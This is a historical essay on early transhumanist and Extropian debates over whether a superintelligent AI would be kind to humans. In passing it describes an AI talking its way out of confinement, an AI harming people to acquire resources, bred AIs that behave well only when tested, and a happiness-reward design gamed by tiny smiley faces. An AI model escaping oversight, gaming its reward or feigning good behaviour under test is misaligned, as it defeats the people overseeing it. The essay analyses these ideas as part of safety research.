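# How early transhumanists argued that human nature would make AI friendly, and what became of the argument

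## Who were the early transhumanists, and where did they argue about AI?

From the early 1990s to the 2010s, people on a few internet mailing lists, and later on blogs, argued about how a machine far more intelligent than any human would treat people. Most of them were transhumanists, members of a small movement that hoped to use technology to escape the limits of human biology. Some expected the machine to be kind, for reasons drawn from human nature. They argued that evolved creatures would build it, or people would raise it, or engineers would copy it from a human brain, and that in any case it would need trading partners and a good reputation, as people do. Others replied that sympathy and fairness come from human evolutionary history, and that a machine would have them only if something gave it those traits.

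Transhumanists wanted longer lives, better memories, steadier moods and sharper minds, and thought that medicine, computing and other technology could supply them. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits Max More, a British-born philosopher who had moved to California, with first defining "transhumanism" in its modern sense. More called his own version extropianism, after "extropy", a made-up opposite of entropy. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, uses "extropy" for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. In the mid-1990s one of the extropian principles was "spontaneous order". *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), traces it to Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand's idea that free markets create order and the state destroys it. When a subscriber asked for the difference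 between transhumanism and extropianism in a word or two, Bostrom (1997) answered that extropians were transhumanists who also held the political doctrine that something like anarcho-capitalism, a market society without a state, is a good thing.

### The lists and the people on them

More and a colleague, Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Perry Metzger started the Extropians mailing list between those dates and, as More (1996) recalled, very soon handed it over. Hal Finney (1996), a programmer and one of the list's regulars, remembered joining in August 1991 and estimated in August 1996 that the list was about five years old.

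New subscribers to the list in 1996 got a long welcome message, which its manager, David McFadzean (1996), reposted that October under the subject line *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. It set out the members' shared interests (life extension, nanotechnology, AI, space, voluntary alternatives to government) and warned that the list was no place "for debating the basics". Anyone who came to defend a natural death at sixty could expect to be refuted and then ignored. The reading list included Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a guide to radical capitalism. These books introduced newcomers to Darwinism, the idea of robots as humanity's offspring, and law without a state, all of which reappear in the arguments about AI.

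Bostrom's history names Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars. Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before becoming an economist. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, joined in 1995. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American teenager, was posting heavily by the mid-1990s and later did more than anyone to make AI's motives a research subject. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build a thinking machine, described the group with both affection and criticism in *The Extropian Creed* (2000), calling them "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks".

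Two older men, Moravec and Vernor Vinge, supplied much of what the others argued over. Moravec, a roboticist, gave the keynote at the Extropy Institute's first conference, in Sunnyvale in 1994. According to IEET, the theme was that robots would inevitably supersede humans. Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His 1993 essay on the "Singularity" gave the mailing lists a common starting point.

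The World Transhumanist Association appeared alongside the Extropy Institute in February 1998. Bostrom had founded it with the British philosopher David Pearce, and Bostrom (1998) announced it on the Extropians list with the aim of making transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline". The association was open to people of all political views, but much of the discussion of AI stayed on the Extropians list. That September Hanson ran the closest thing the group had to a formal debate. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the Extropians list then held an open discussion for two weeks. Yudkowsky thought More's comments underestimated how different from humans an AI would probably be, and began drafting a long paper on how to build one.

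In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, launched a restricted mailing list for people who meant to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. Its charter relayed complaints that the Extropians list had too little about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. Philosophy, ethics and morality were off the agenda, and anyone who wanted to discuss them was to go back to the Extropians list. A longer-lasting successor, SL4, was named after "shock level four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how startling people find a technology. A surviving SL4 message quotes a post from 12 March 2000, so the list was running by then. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one, and moderators steered it towards advanced topics. In July 2000 Yudkowsky set up the Singularity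 Institute, a non-profit for building safe advanced AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The argument then moved to blogs. *Overcoming Bias* opened in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers, and Yudkowsky's almost daily essays there led to *LessWrong*, a group blog that opened in 2009.

### How much of the argument survives

Nobody but the old subscribers can read the first five years of the Extropians list. Its rules required a poster's permission before anyone forwarded a message, and Tim Freeman (1996), a subscriber, concluded that "anything of value that happened on that list is essentially lost". He was a little too pessimistic. When Yudkowsky complained in 1999 that the Extropians had thrown away source material for the schoolbooks of the future, More replied that he had practically all of it and believed at least a couple of others did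 too. These copies are private, but Deku-shrub, a writer on *LessWrong*, has pieced together most of the magazine's issues from 1988 to 1996.

The extropians list has been public since about mid-1996, though some people still say that everything before 1998 is private. In *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, posted on 3 August 1996, More (1996) gave the address of a public archive begun "just a couple of weeks ago", and wrote the same day that the list "has always been private, but now it's not". Public mirrors hold the posts from 1996 and 1997, including these. The agreement on privacy covers only earlier posts. The record for 1999 has a smaller gap, because members of the Singularitarian list were to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the sender had marked them public.

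The public archives are large and untidy. The *Extropians* archive index for August 2000 alone has 1,633 messages, dated from 1996 to 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were wrong. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* is a recent edition that its maker built with the AI model Claude. It first covered 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over some eight years. After Adrian Tymes pointed out that the list had continued under a new name on another platform, the maker added those messages, bringing the total to 256,000 over twenty years. Readers can browse by author, thread, keyword tag and topic cluster, but they cannot search by meaning.

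No systematic study of the archive seems to have appeared. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) read it informally and, in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, reports surprise at how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk was already there in 1996. It is harder to tell how many subscribers held these ideas. The 2,000 people who posted wrote 65 messages each on average, but posting on lists is never that even, and a few dozen regulars can easily look like a movement. People who read and never posted left no trace, and the rule against debating the basics kept some kinds of doubters away.

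Polls would help, but nobody seems to have polled the list on whether AI would be kind. Subscribers did discuss a poll in January 1997. It was about which ends mattered most and how to reach them, and Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: POLL: Proto-Survey v.2*, was mostly occupied with whether Extropian art belonged on it. Later surveys come near the question and miss it:

- In a survey of World Transhumanist Association members that *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) cites, 70% supported human rights for robots that think and feel like humans "and aren't a threat". That is about how people should treat robots.
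- The futurist Bruce Klein got 888 answers in 2007 to an online question about when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. Roughly half named a date before 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*.
- IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* reports that a third of the transhumanists in another survey were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism, the belief that a Singularity is coming and worth working for.

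So the archive is good evidence of who made which argument, when, and how others replied, but poor evidence of what "the transhumanists" believed as a group. Recollections don't settle this either, since the early speakers still disagree. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a reunion debate in which Yudkowsky held that advanced AI is a major threat to human existence, while others stressed the danger of not building it.

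### Vinge's essay and the vocabulary of the debate

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. Vinge took the core of the argument from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work will design better machines than people can. Those machines will design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" will follow. Vinge called the result a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

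Vinge thought such a machine might cause human extinction. He argued that confining it would fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and human competition would favour machines without them. The only hint he gave that it might be kind was Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", the principle that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge thought it a wonderful idea, but added that most of his friends didn't believe it because it is so hard to say what the superior party gains. He also pointed to an alternative, amplifying human intelligence, for which the hardest design problems were already solved.

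People on the lists developed a vocabulary for this picture. A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including physics, fiction writing and negotiation. They also called it an "SI", ">AI" or "Power". One of the pessimists, den Otter, saw a considerable chance that the Singularity would kill most people, and concluded that the rational course was to become an SI oneself.

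A *seed AI* is an AI built to improve its own design, such as a program that rewrites its learning code and then uses the better code for the next rewrite. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In a hard takeoff, a laboratory might have a program as good as a competent engineer in March and be unable to follow its work by April. In a soft takeoff, the same change might take ten years, while rivals catch up and legislatures pass laws.

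An *emulation* is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Bostrom's history describes making one by scanning the brain in enough detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running that structure on a powerful computer. An emulation of a violinist would remember her first lesson. Early writers called this an "upload", and Hanson calls it an "em".

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to a final goal. Early texts call these "supergoals" and "subgoals". If someone saves money to visit a sister, the visit is the final goal and the money is the instrumental one. An *evolved social motive* is a drive that humans evolved through natural selection while living in groups, like the anger that makes people punish a cheat even when punishing harms them more than the cheating did. *Anthropomorphism*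 means assuming without a reason that a non-human mind has human motives, for instance that a computer must resent being switched off because you would.

Yudkowsky uses *Friendly AI*, with a capital F, to mean an AI whose goals reliably benefit people. An AI that is friendly in the ordinary sense merely treats people well. A trading program that is honest with its customers only because honesty is profitable is friendly but not Friendly, since it may stop being honest if honesty stops being profitable.

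### The arguments for a kind machine

The case that AI would be kind because of human nature, or something like it, came in five versions:

1. Evolved beings will make the AI, and some of their social motives will pass into it, whether they intend this or not.
2. An AI that grows up among people and learns from them, as a child does, will come to care about them.
3. If the first superintelligence is an emulation, or grows out of one, it will start with human feelings because it starts as a human.
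4. AIs will gain more from trade than from theft, and will keep to the law for the reasons that people and firms do.
5. An AI will want standing in the eyes of others, and good behaviour is how one earns it.

Each of these arguments depends on the AI resembling a human being in some way. The first three and the fifth depend on it having a humanlike mind. The argument from trade depends only on the AI being in something like a human's position, with partners it cannot easily rob or replace.

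People on the lists also claimed, separately, that intelligence itself brings good morals, because a clever enough mind would work out what is right and then do it. This claim doesn't depend on an AI resembling humans. If it is true, it applies to an emulation, a program written from scratch and the machines of another species, regardless of childhoods or contracts. Showing that an AI lacks human motives therefore doesn't refute the claim, though its generality makes it much bolder than the other five.

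## Would machines made by evolved beings inherit human social motives?

In September 2000, two months after Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute, a subscriber posting as Zero Powers asked the Extropians list why an AI would want to be friendly to people. Another subscriber, xgl, doubted that an engineered mind with "no parents, no siblings, no competition, no breast-feeding" would feel anything like gratitude. Michael Lorrey (2000) disagreed in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* He wrote that a superintelligence developed by humans would be a product of millions of years of evolution, and that only one that sprang from nothing would fit xgl's description. He expected a human-made superintelligence to realize quickly that it owed its existence to its creators and, like a child, still needed their help to become independent. He also expected it to pick up market principles and work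 for people in return for computing power.

Later that week Jon Reeves asked why an AI would want to be *un*friendly. He argued that killing or enslaving several billion people would take even a superintelligence a lot of time and energy, and he couldn't see the motive. He also said that most sapient beings think diversity is very important, and asked why an AI wouldn't.

Put together, the posts make an argument like this:

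1. Natural selection gave humans their social motives, such as gratitude and a liking for variety.
2. Humans will build the AI, so the AI is a product of natural selection too.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent product of natural selection has such motives.
4. So the AI will feel that it owes humans something and will like having them around.
5. An AI without these motives is a malfunctioning exception, and its overseers can shut it down.

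Neither man stated the third premise, but the conclusion depends on it. Lorrey came closest when he said that any being of higher intelligence is curious, and cited people, dolphins and apes as evidence.

### A goal needs a source

Yudkowsky replied to Lorrey that an AI built by humans would be "a causal result of entities which were shaped" by evolution, but wouldn't necessarily share the behaviour evolution gave them. A bicycle is also a causal result of evolved beings, but we don't expect it to feel gratitude. Selection shapes things that vary, copy themselves, and survive or die according to how they vary. Lorrey's AI has no such history, so the second premise is true only in a sense too weak to support the third. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Lorrey had given the AI a wish for independence without explaining where it came from.

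Yudkowsky put the same demand to Reeves. Valuing diversity is a goal, so Reeves had to explain how it would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". If the answer is that diversity makes the universe shinier, then wanting a shinier universe is also a goal that needs explaining. Reeves could only have meant most humans by "most sapients", and Yudkowsky doubted that the claim was true even of them. Asked what motive a machine would have to exterminate people, Yudkowsky answered "None." He thought the danger was that the machine would see no particular difference between humans and other matter and would use humans "for spare parts".

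Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* quotes the best-known later version of this reply, that the AI neither loves you nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". The paper also addresses Reeves's point about effort. Humans don't want to lose their resources to the AI, so they are a threat to its plans, which gives it a reason to spend effort on them even if it doesn't dislike them.

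Lorrey partly conceded that afternoon, writing that Yudkowsky's statement would be appropriate if programmers started from scratch. But he predicted that they wouldn't, because the human mind is the only design known to work and programmers hate rewriting existing code. He added that a young AI's only information would come from human civilisation, so it would be strongly humanlike at least for a while. Both arguments are better than his original one about descent. The first is about copying the brain, and the second is about learning from what people have written and done.

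Gratitude towards one's makers is an unreliable basis for friendliness, even in creatures that feel gratitude. Later in the month, Samantha Atkins suggested that a superintelligence might respect humans as its progenitors, then answered herself: "Go tell it to the chimps." Eugene Leitl asked whether she had any sentimental attachment to cyanobacteria, which are technically our progenitors too. People mostly feel grateful to parents, friends and benefactors they can picture, so an AI could inherit human gratitude and still feel that it owes us about as little as we feel we owe cyanobacteria.

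### Adaptations, fitness and the space of possible minds

Yudkowsky based his view of motives on evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind as a collection of adaptations to the lives of our ancestors. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, gave the principle he relied on most: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Fitness here means success at leaving descendants. An animal acts on reflexes, appetites and emotions that helped its ancestors do this, whether or not they still help, rather than working out what would leave the most descendants. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates this with taste buds. If they maximised fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

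Yudkowsky gave a more abstract example, a creature that does well whenever it turns a number into 67. One mutation gives it a reflex to add 4 to 63. Later mutations make it add 5 to 62, 7 to 60, 3 to 64, 2 to 65 and 1 to 66. An observer might conclude that the creature wants 67, but when it meets 61, for which it has no good reflex, it adds 8 and gets 69. If the environment changes so that 68 becomes the best number, the reflexes have to change one at a time over many generations. A general rule, "subtract what you have from the target and add the difference", would need only one change, but evolution has no foresight and never produced it.

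On this view, programmers have motives like gratitude because genes helped build the brain machinery for them, and writing software doesn't copy that machinery into the software. Yudkowsky's rule was that complex adaptations don't appear in source code by themselves.

He and others later pictured this as a space of possible minds, in which each point is a design for a mind. All humans, from Einstein to the average reader, sit in one small cluster because they share a brain anatomy. Lorrey's dolphins and apes widen the sample a little, but they are also social mammals shaped by natural selection. So all our experience of other minds comes from one corner of the space, as do the instincts we use to guess what others feel. When Atkins suggested that an intelligence built by linking human minds would be more likely to empathise with people, Yudkowsky told her, "You grew up on a human planet and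 you got some weird ideas."

This picture is a good argument against the claim about "most sapients" but a weaker one against Lorrey's second attempt. It implies that a mind picked at random from the space of possible minds would probably lack human motives. But engineers start at one point in that space and work outwards rather than picking at random, and Lorrey predicted that they would start near the human cluster.

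Evolutionary psychology is contested, so it matters how far Yudkowsky's reply depends on it. David Buller summarises the theory as holding that the mind consists of "hundreds or thousands" of "genetically specified" modules, each an adaptation to a particular problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists untestable storytelling among the standard objections, and gene-culture coevolution, in which culture and genes shape each other, among the rival approaches. Yudkowsky's reply requires only that human social motives depend on some structure that an AI lacks unless something supplies it, which could be true even if the mind doesn't have thousands of modules. But if culture and learning account for more of those motives than Tooby and Cosmides allowed, an AI could learn more of them, and the reply would count less against the arguments from upbringing and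 from human writing.

Bill Hibbard disputed much else in the Singularity Institute's plans but agreed about where values come from. His *SIAI critique* holds that values can only come from other values. *Robot Ethics*, a philosopher's answer to Yudkowsky, proposes deliberately building artificial agents with a nature like ours. It argues that an ethics like ours will follow from that nature, though with no more guarantee than there is for people. This keeps the conclusion of the inheritance argument but relies on design instead of inheritance.

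### *Creating Friendly AI* and the punched machine

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) expanded these list posts into a design theory of nearly 280 pages. The theory covers any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world, including one far beyond human level, so designers must not rely on the AI being slow, misinformed or locked up. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI has a single supergoal, Friendliness. Every other goal, from satisfying curiosity to gaining more memory, is a subgoal that has value only while it is likely to serve the supergoal.

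An AI like this could rewrite its own goals, and Yudkowsky didn't propose to prevent that. He compared it to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but didn't want to, because people would have been hurt. He argued that a Friendly AI would choose to stay Friendly for the same reason, and would also correct any mistakes in the programmers' description of Friendliness. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote, and he had little patience with proposals for unbreakable rules or for laws requiring them. Goertzel called Yudkowsky's account the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

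The chapter on anthropomorphism contains the full answer to the inheritance argument, mostly through the example of a punch in the nose. When a human is punched, adrenaline flows, the hands make fists and the stance changes before any thought occurs. Yudkowsky asked what an AI without these reflexes would have to work out before it hit back.

1. An infant AI notices an unexpected bad event and decides not to stand there next time. Many things led to the damage, but its own position is the only one it both understands and controls.
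2. Moving won't help if someone aimed the fist, because the next one will follow it. To see this the AI needs a model of the attacker's mind, in which the attacker wanted to do damage and chose a punch as the means. It could then try to block the fist, change the decision or remove the motive. Hitting back still isn't an obvious option. A young AI might ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should be punching itself every so often.
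3. It has to realise that *it* is the target. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs a city's traffic and needs 512 gigabytes of memory to do so. Someone who hates it pulls out one gigabyte. The AI can tell that this is bad for traffic, but why should it guess that the person meant to hurt "the AI", and not the memory or the traffic?
4. It needs the idea of an enemy, someone who wants you to fail at whatever you are trying to do. It might get this from chess.
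5. It has to know that people hit less often when they expect to be hit back. Knowing about tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, might suggest a return punch, but doesn't show that one would pay here. It probably wouldn't, with a crowd of onlookers shouting for the machine's destruction.

Humans skip all five steps because evolution built the answer in.

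People often told Yudkowsky that a mature AI would then give itself a reflex to retaliate, for the sake of efficiency. He grew tired of this and wrote the conversation out as a script with blanks for the instinct in question. He argued that a brain has to prepare its responses in advance because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, while a processor running two billion steps a second can redo the reasoning each time and lose almost nothing. He estimated that a built-in reflex would make the AI between 0.01% and 1% more efficient, but it would also make the AI retaliate when that worked against its own goals. He thought the AI would do better to keep retaliation as a subgoal and drop it when it didn't help.

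The example is a thought experiment about a machine nobody had built, and it assumes that the AI starts almost blank. Yudkowsky noticed a gap in this himself, and allowed in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might simply retrieve "punch back" from its memories of human literature, though it might just as easily go for the attacker's throat, or start crying and complain that it was no longer loved. This concession matters much more now that models are trained on human text than it did in 2001.

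### The same reply removes spite

Returning a favour takes nearly the same five steps as returning the punch. The AI has to recognise that someone meant to be kind, that they meant to help the AI in particular, and that returning the kindness is worth the trouble. So the reply that rules out gratitude in an AI also rules out grudges.

Yudkowsky saw early that human social motives are products of evolution. When Zero Powers said that in the AI's place he would feel that lesser minds were exploiting him with their "puny, little problems", Yudkowsky replied that he naturally would, because he was a human with evolved equipment for detecting cheats and avoiding exploitation. xgl made the same point about self-interest, calling it an evolved adaptation and doubting that a superintelligence would feel any special attachment to its "self". *Creating Friendly AI* applies the point to rebellion, which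 Yudkowsky thought natural only to creatures whose ancestors had reason to resent low rank in a tribe.

The deepest of these differences, he argued, was selfishness. Evolved beings have goals centred on themselves because selection acts mostly on individuals, but a designed mind's goals need not centre on itself. If someone points at a young AI and says "Look at that!", it will turn round to see what is behind it. Its selflessness would not be a noble sacrifice, as it might be in a human, because it would never have had any self-interest to give up.

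Yudkowsky extended this to beliefs with a story about four equally able people who want to be chief of their tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone. The third wants to serve the tribe and sincerely but wrongly expects to do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about it, but the tribe has evolved to spot liars. The third wins, and over many generations selection favours people who honestly overrate themselves. An AI without this history has no more reason to slant its beliefs in its own favour than in favour of "an arbitrarily selected tadpole in some puddle".

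For Yudkowsky at the time, this made an AI safer than a human given the same power. Humans have to fight their selfishness and often fail without noticing, whereas an AI could be made Friendly without having any motives to the contrary. On 18 September 2000 he wrote of his planned AI, "All else being equal, it should be friendly." He also told Zero Powers that if all final goals are ultimately arbitrary, the superintelligence should do what we ask "for lack of anything better to do".

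That last step breaks his own rule, because doing what people ask is also a goal and needs a source in the code as much as diversity does. An AI with no goals of its own might do nothing instead of obeying.

The optimistic argument is also flawed because an AI's lack of spite would not make up for its lack of kindness. Without kindness, it has no reason of its own to spare people, and it could still have reasons other than spite to harm them. Those reasons come from whatever goal it has, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. Writers on AI later called this instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means.

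A footnote in *Creating Friendly AI* describes a traffic AI that wants traffic to flow and might start running over pedestrians, without ill will, because it has never occurred to it that this is bad. Yudkowsky's confidence therefore rested on the programmers putting the right goal in. By 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he was describing how this could go wrong. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He now thought that wiping out humanity was easier than getting the goal right, and that one way to do it was "Probing around in AI design space to find a few things that work".

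### Breeding friendly machines

In the same thread, J. R. Molloy proposed giving AI the history of selection it lacked. Developers would copy their first AI into a population of millions, let the friendliest members reproduce and terminate the rest. Molloy expected that after many generations the survivors would be docile and helpful, and that by the time they passed human intelligence they would be more trustworthy than any human.

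Selection acts on the machine only in this version of the argument, so Yudkowsky's first reply doesn't apply to it. Matt Gingell's doubt about programming affection into a seed AI also applies to breeding. He compared programming in affection to expecting a friendly strain of bacteria to evolve into friendly people. The early stages might keep some of what the makers intended, he said, but none of them could foresee how a much better brain would behave. Molloy answered that nobody could know about the bacteria without running the experiment. Leitl thought a friendly result extremely unlikely, and warned that AIs can copy themselves faster than anyone can add computers, so they would soon compete for scarce room whatever their breeders had intended.

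*Creating Friendly AI* makes a more precise objection, that selection produces what the test rewards. AIs bred for their results at chess will evolve an instinct to protect pawns, but none to protect their own memory, because nothing in the tournament threatens it. Even if the first AI played chess only in order to reproduce, its descendants would just want to win at chess. The breeders of Molloy's herd would likewise select for whatever looks friendly to them. An AI that cares about people would pass, but so would one that behaves well only under test conditions. Yudkowsky doubted that any test could cover as wide a range of situations as the real world. He allowed that breeding might work if the first generation was already Friendly and understood why, since its members might screen out harmful mutations themselves. But then the kindness would come from the design of the first generation,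 and breeding would at best preserve it.

### Would other projects crowd out a wish to destroy?

Four years earlier Eric Watt Forste had argued that a superintelligence could be peaceful regardless of who built it. He was answering Bostrom, who had claimed on 3 September 1996 that a single malicious AI, a million times faster than a human brain, could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, agreed that it could if that were its main project, but doubted that such a project would survive in a mind with many others. Destroying civilisation would hinder every other project that human cooperation could help with, so those projects would weaken the destructive one. In people, he wrote, a taste for blood usually loses out to the desire for sex, money and "power-by-consent", which are hard to get through violence in a modern society. The strength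 of this effect depends on how violent the society is. He expected superintelligence to make it stronger.

Forste gave no formula, but the argument fits in a line. Let *d* be the value the machine places on destroying humanity, *w* the value it places on each of its other projects, and *c* the share of that project it would lose if humans were gone. It destroys humanity only if

*d* > the sum of *w* × *c* over all its other projects.

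A machine with many projects that depend on people would lose more by harming them than it would gain, even if it hated them strongly. This is a decent argument against malice, and it holds even if the machine isn't humanlike.

The weak point is the value of *c*, which Forste thought was large. He wrote that a superintelligence can only compute, so it needs sensors and limbs to get anything done, and it would find five billion people who were sophisticated computers with both already attached. He also argued, following Hayek, that people hold local knowledge that can be collected only through prices. Dan Clemmensen replied that all this had only short-term value. With nanotechnology, or even ordinary robots, he argued, a superintelligence could within weeks have more sensors and limbs than all of humanity, without needing contracts or management.

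If Clemmensen is right, *c* falls to zero, and it can go below zero when people occupy matter and energy that a project could use. The sum on the right is then negative. Even if *d* is zero, meaning the machine has no wish to harm anyone, zero is still greater than the sum, and humanity is wiped out. Adding more projects of this kind makes the sum more negative. Clemmensen's example was an AI that decides its goals are best served by as much computing capacity as possible, converts everything available, and wipes out humanity "as a trivial side effect". He could think of many goals that would lead to this outcome. The reply Yudkowsky gave Reeves in 2000 had therefore already appeared on the list in 1996.

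Forste did attach a condition. He thought people would have little to fear from a "true value pluralist", a mind that gets bored unless it is pursuing many unrelated projects at once. Such a mind might well have a project that needs living people, and *c* would then be high for at least that project. But his evidence was that the brightest humans behave this way, and a machine's boredom, like any other motive, would need a source. His argument had not seemed to depend on machines' descent from humans, but here it does.

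Forste wondered whether he was "being an ostrich about this" and asked for solid counterarguments. Clemmensen supplied one but took no comfort from it. He had written the day before that an AI that didn't actively want to preserve humanity would probably destroy it as a side effect. He expected a superintelligence within a decade and hoped that it would discover "a compelling reason to be nice to humanity", but admitted he couldn't offer one.

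## Could an AI be brought up, or built, to care about people as humans do?

A week before Bostrom's warning about a malicious AI, people in the same 1996 thread were discussing how a machine might acquire decent values. More had written that superintelligences in the computer networks could extort a great deal from people if they wanted to, so researchers should pay attention to the motives they built in. Sandberg agreed on 27 August, but thought that such values "might be hard to code". He liked an idea from the science fiction writer David Brin, who suggested in "Lungfish" and other stories that AIs be raised a bit like human children so that they acquire human values.

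### Raising an AI like a child

Sandberg imagined that an AI living on the internet might join the struggle against censorship, because censorship would limit it. It might also side with people against Microsoft, whose products might not suit a mind spread over many different machines. In both cases the AI supports a human cause because it has something to gain. A well-raised child also cares when someone else gets hurt, even if the child loses nothing, and Sandberg's examples don't show an AI with that kind of concern.

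Brin used the idea again in his novel *Existence* (2012). In a 2023 essay for *Wired*, he put more weight on giving each AI a registered identity and having AIs hold one another to account, which is closer to law than to parenting. Goertzel made upbringing a research plan. In 2008 he and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj adapted psychologists' theories of children's moral development into stages for an AI to pass through. The next year they proposed an "AGI Preschool", a virtual nursery where teachers would play and talk with a young AI. Goertzel's company built virtual dogs that learned tricks in the online world Second Life through imitation and reward, but learning to fetch a stick is much simpler than developing a conscience, and the moral curriculum remained a proposal.

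Yudkowsky had often heard such plans, and he answered them in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The name comes from a television show someone had described to him, in which the heroes capture an alien ship, pry off the lever that makes it dematerialise and carry it back to their own ship, which can then dematerialise too. Yudkowsky thought people who want to raise an AI with loving parents make the same mistake of taking the lever without the machinery it controls. The parents' kindness is the lever, and the child's brain is the machinery. We overlook the machinery because every child has it, whereas we notice kindness because it varies from home to home.

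Yudkowsky supported this with a point from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs genes for the coat, for sensing cold and for connecting the two, while an animal that is always furry needs only the genes for the coat. A response that seems to come from the environment therefore takes more built-in design, and the same is true of how children take in culture. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of languages without a common grammar end up speaking a language that has one, so their brains must add something that was not in what they heard. Soviet educators could not raise selfless workers, because no childhood sets off that response in a human. Yudkowsky's example was "Try raising a fish as a Mormon", which would fail because a fish lacks the machinery to respond to that upbringing.

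He concluded that unconditional niceness would be easier to program than niceness that appears only after a good upbringing. A machine with the goal of having as many paperclips as possible would still have that goal after a loving upbringing. He also saw no point in building an AI that misbehaves to test its limits and needs punishing, when it could simply ask what the limits are.

This is a good argument against expecting a blank machine to learn kindness just from being treated kindly. It is weaker against machine learning, because Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing the child's responses "line by line". Training can produce responses that no programmer wrote, much as natural selection did, so the question reopened once companies trained models on human writing. But training has the same weakness as Molloy's breeding scheme, since an AI that only imitates kindness can give the same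 responses as one that cares about people.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that *Creating Friendly AI* let the AI work out what Friendliness was after it became superintelligent, and left the values that would guide it until then to unnamed "programmers". He feared that the corporations and governments paying for the largest machines would choose profit and power as those values, and he wanted regulation to stop them. Yudkowsky thought such people were more likely to destroy the world by accident than to take it over. But he did not object to teaching an AI, and he granted that his theory was unfinished until it specified how to do so, which he said he was working on.

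### Hibbard's happy machines

Hibbard had published his own answer in 2001. He wanted to give machines emotions in place of laws, above all "unconditional love for all humans", and he proposed to build this love out of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever brings it reward. The design goes as follows:

1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
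2. Hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine, as its innate values, so that it gets a positive reward when people are happy and a negative one when they are unhappy.
3. Have the machine learn to predict how happy people will be in future, and use those predictions as values too.

Yudkowsky attacked the design in a draft book chapter in 2006, reusing the example of tiny smiley faces from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He asked whether a network that learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would count a microscopic picture of a smile as a smile. He compared this to a story about a US Army network that was trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks and those without had been taken in different weather. The story may be apocryphal, as Yudkowsky later noted, but networks do make this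 type of mistake.

His objection is easier to see with some notation. Let *h*(*x*) be how happy people really are in a situation *x*, and *r*(*x*) the score the recogniser gives it. Training makes *r* agree with *h* on a set *T* of situations that the trainers could show the recogniser. The machine then looks for the highest *r* in a different set *A*, which contains all the situations it can bring about. While the machine is weak, *A* is much like *T*, and it gets a high score by making people happy. As the machine grows more capable, *A* gets larger but *r* stays the same, and *A* may come to include situations where *r* is enormous and *h* is zero. Greater intelligence also makes the machine better at finding those situations.

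Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than we do, and "certainly" wouldn't mistake molecular smileys for human smiles. Yudkowsky thought this pictured the AI as someone who reads the code and hands it back if it is wrong, whereas "the AI *is* the code." He argued that a young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for making them. Once it can, it makes so many that they outweigh people's "frantic frowns."

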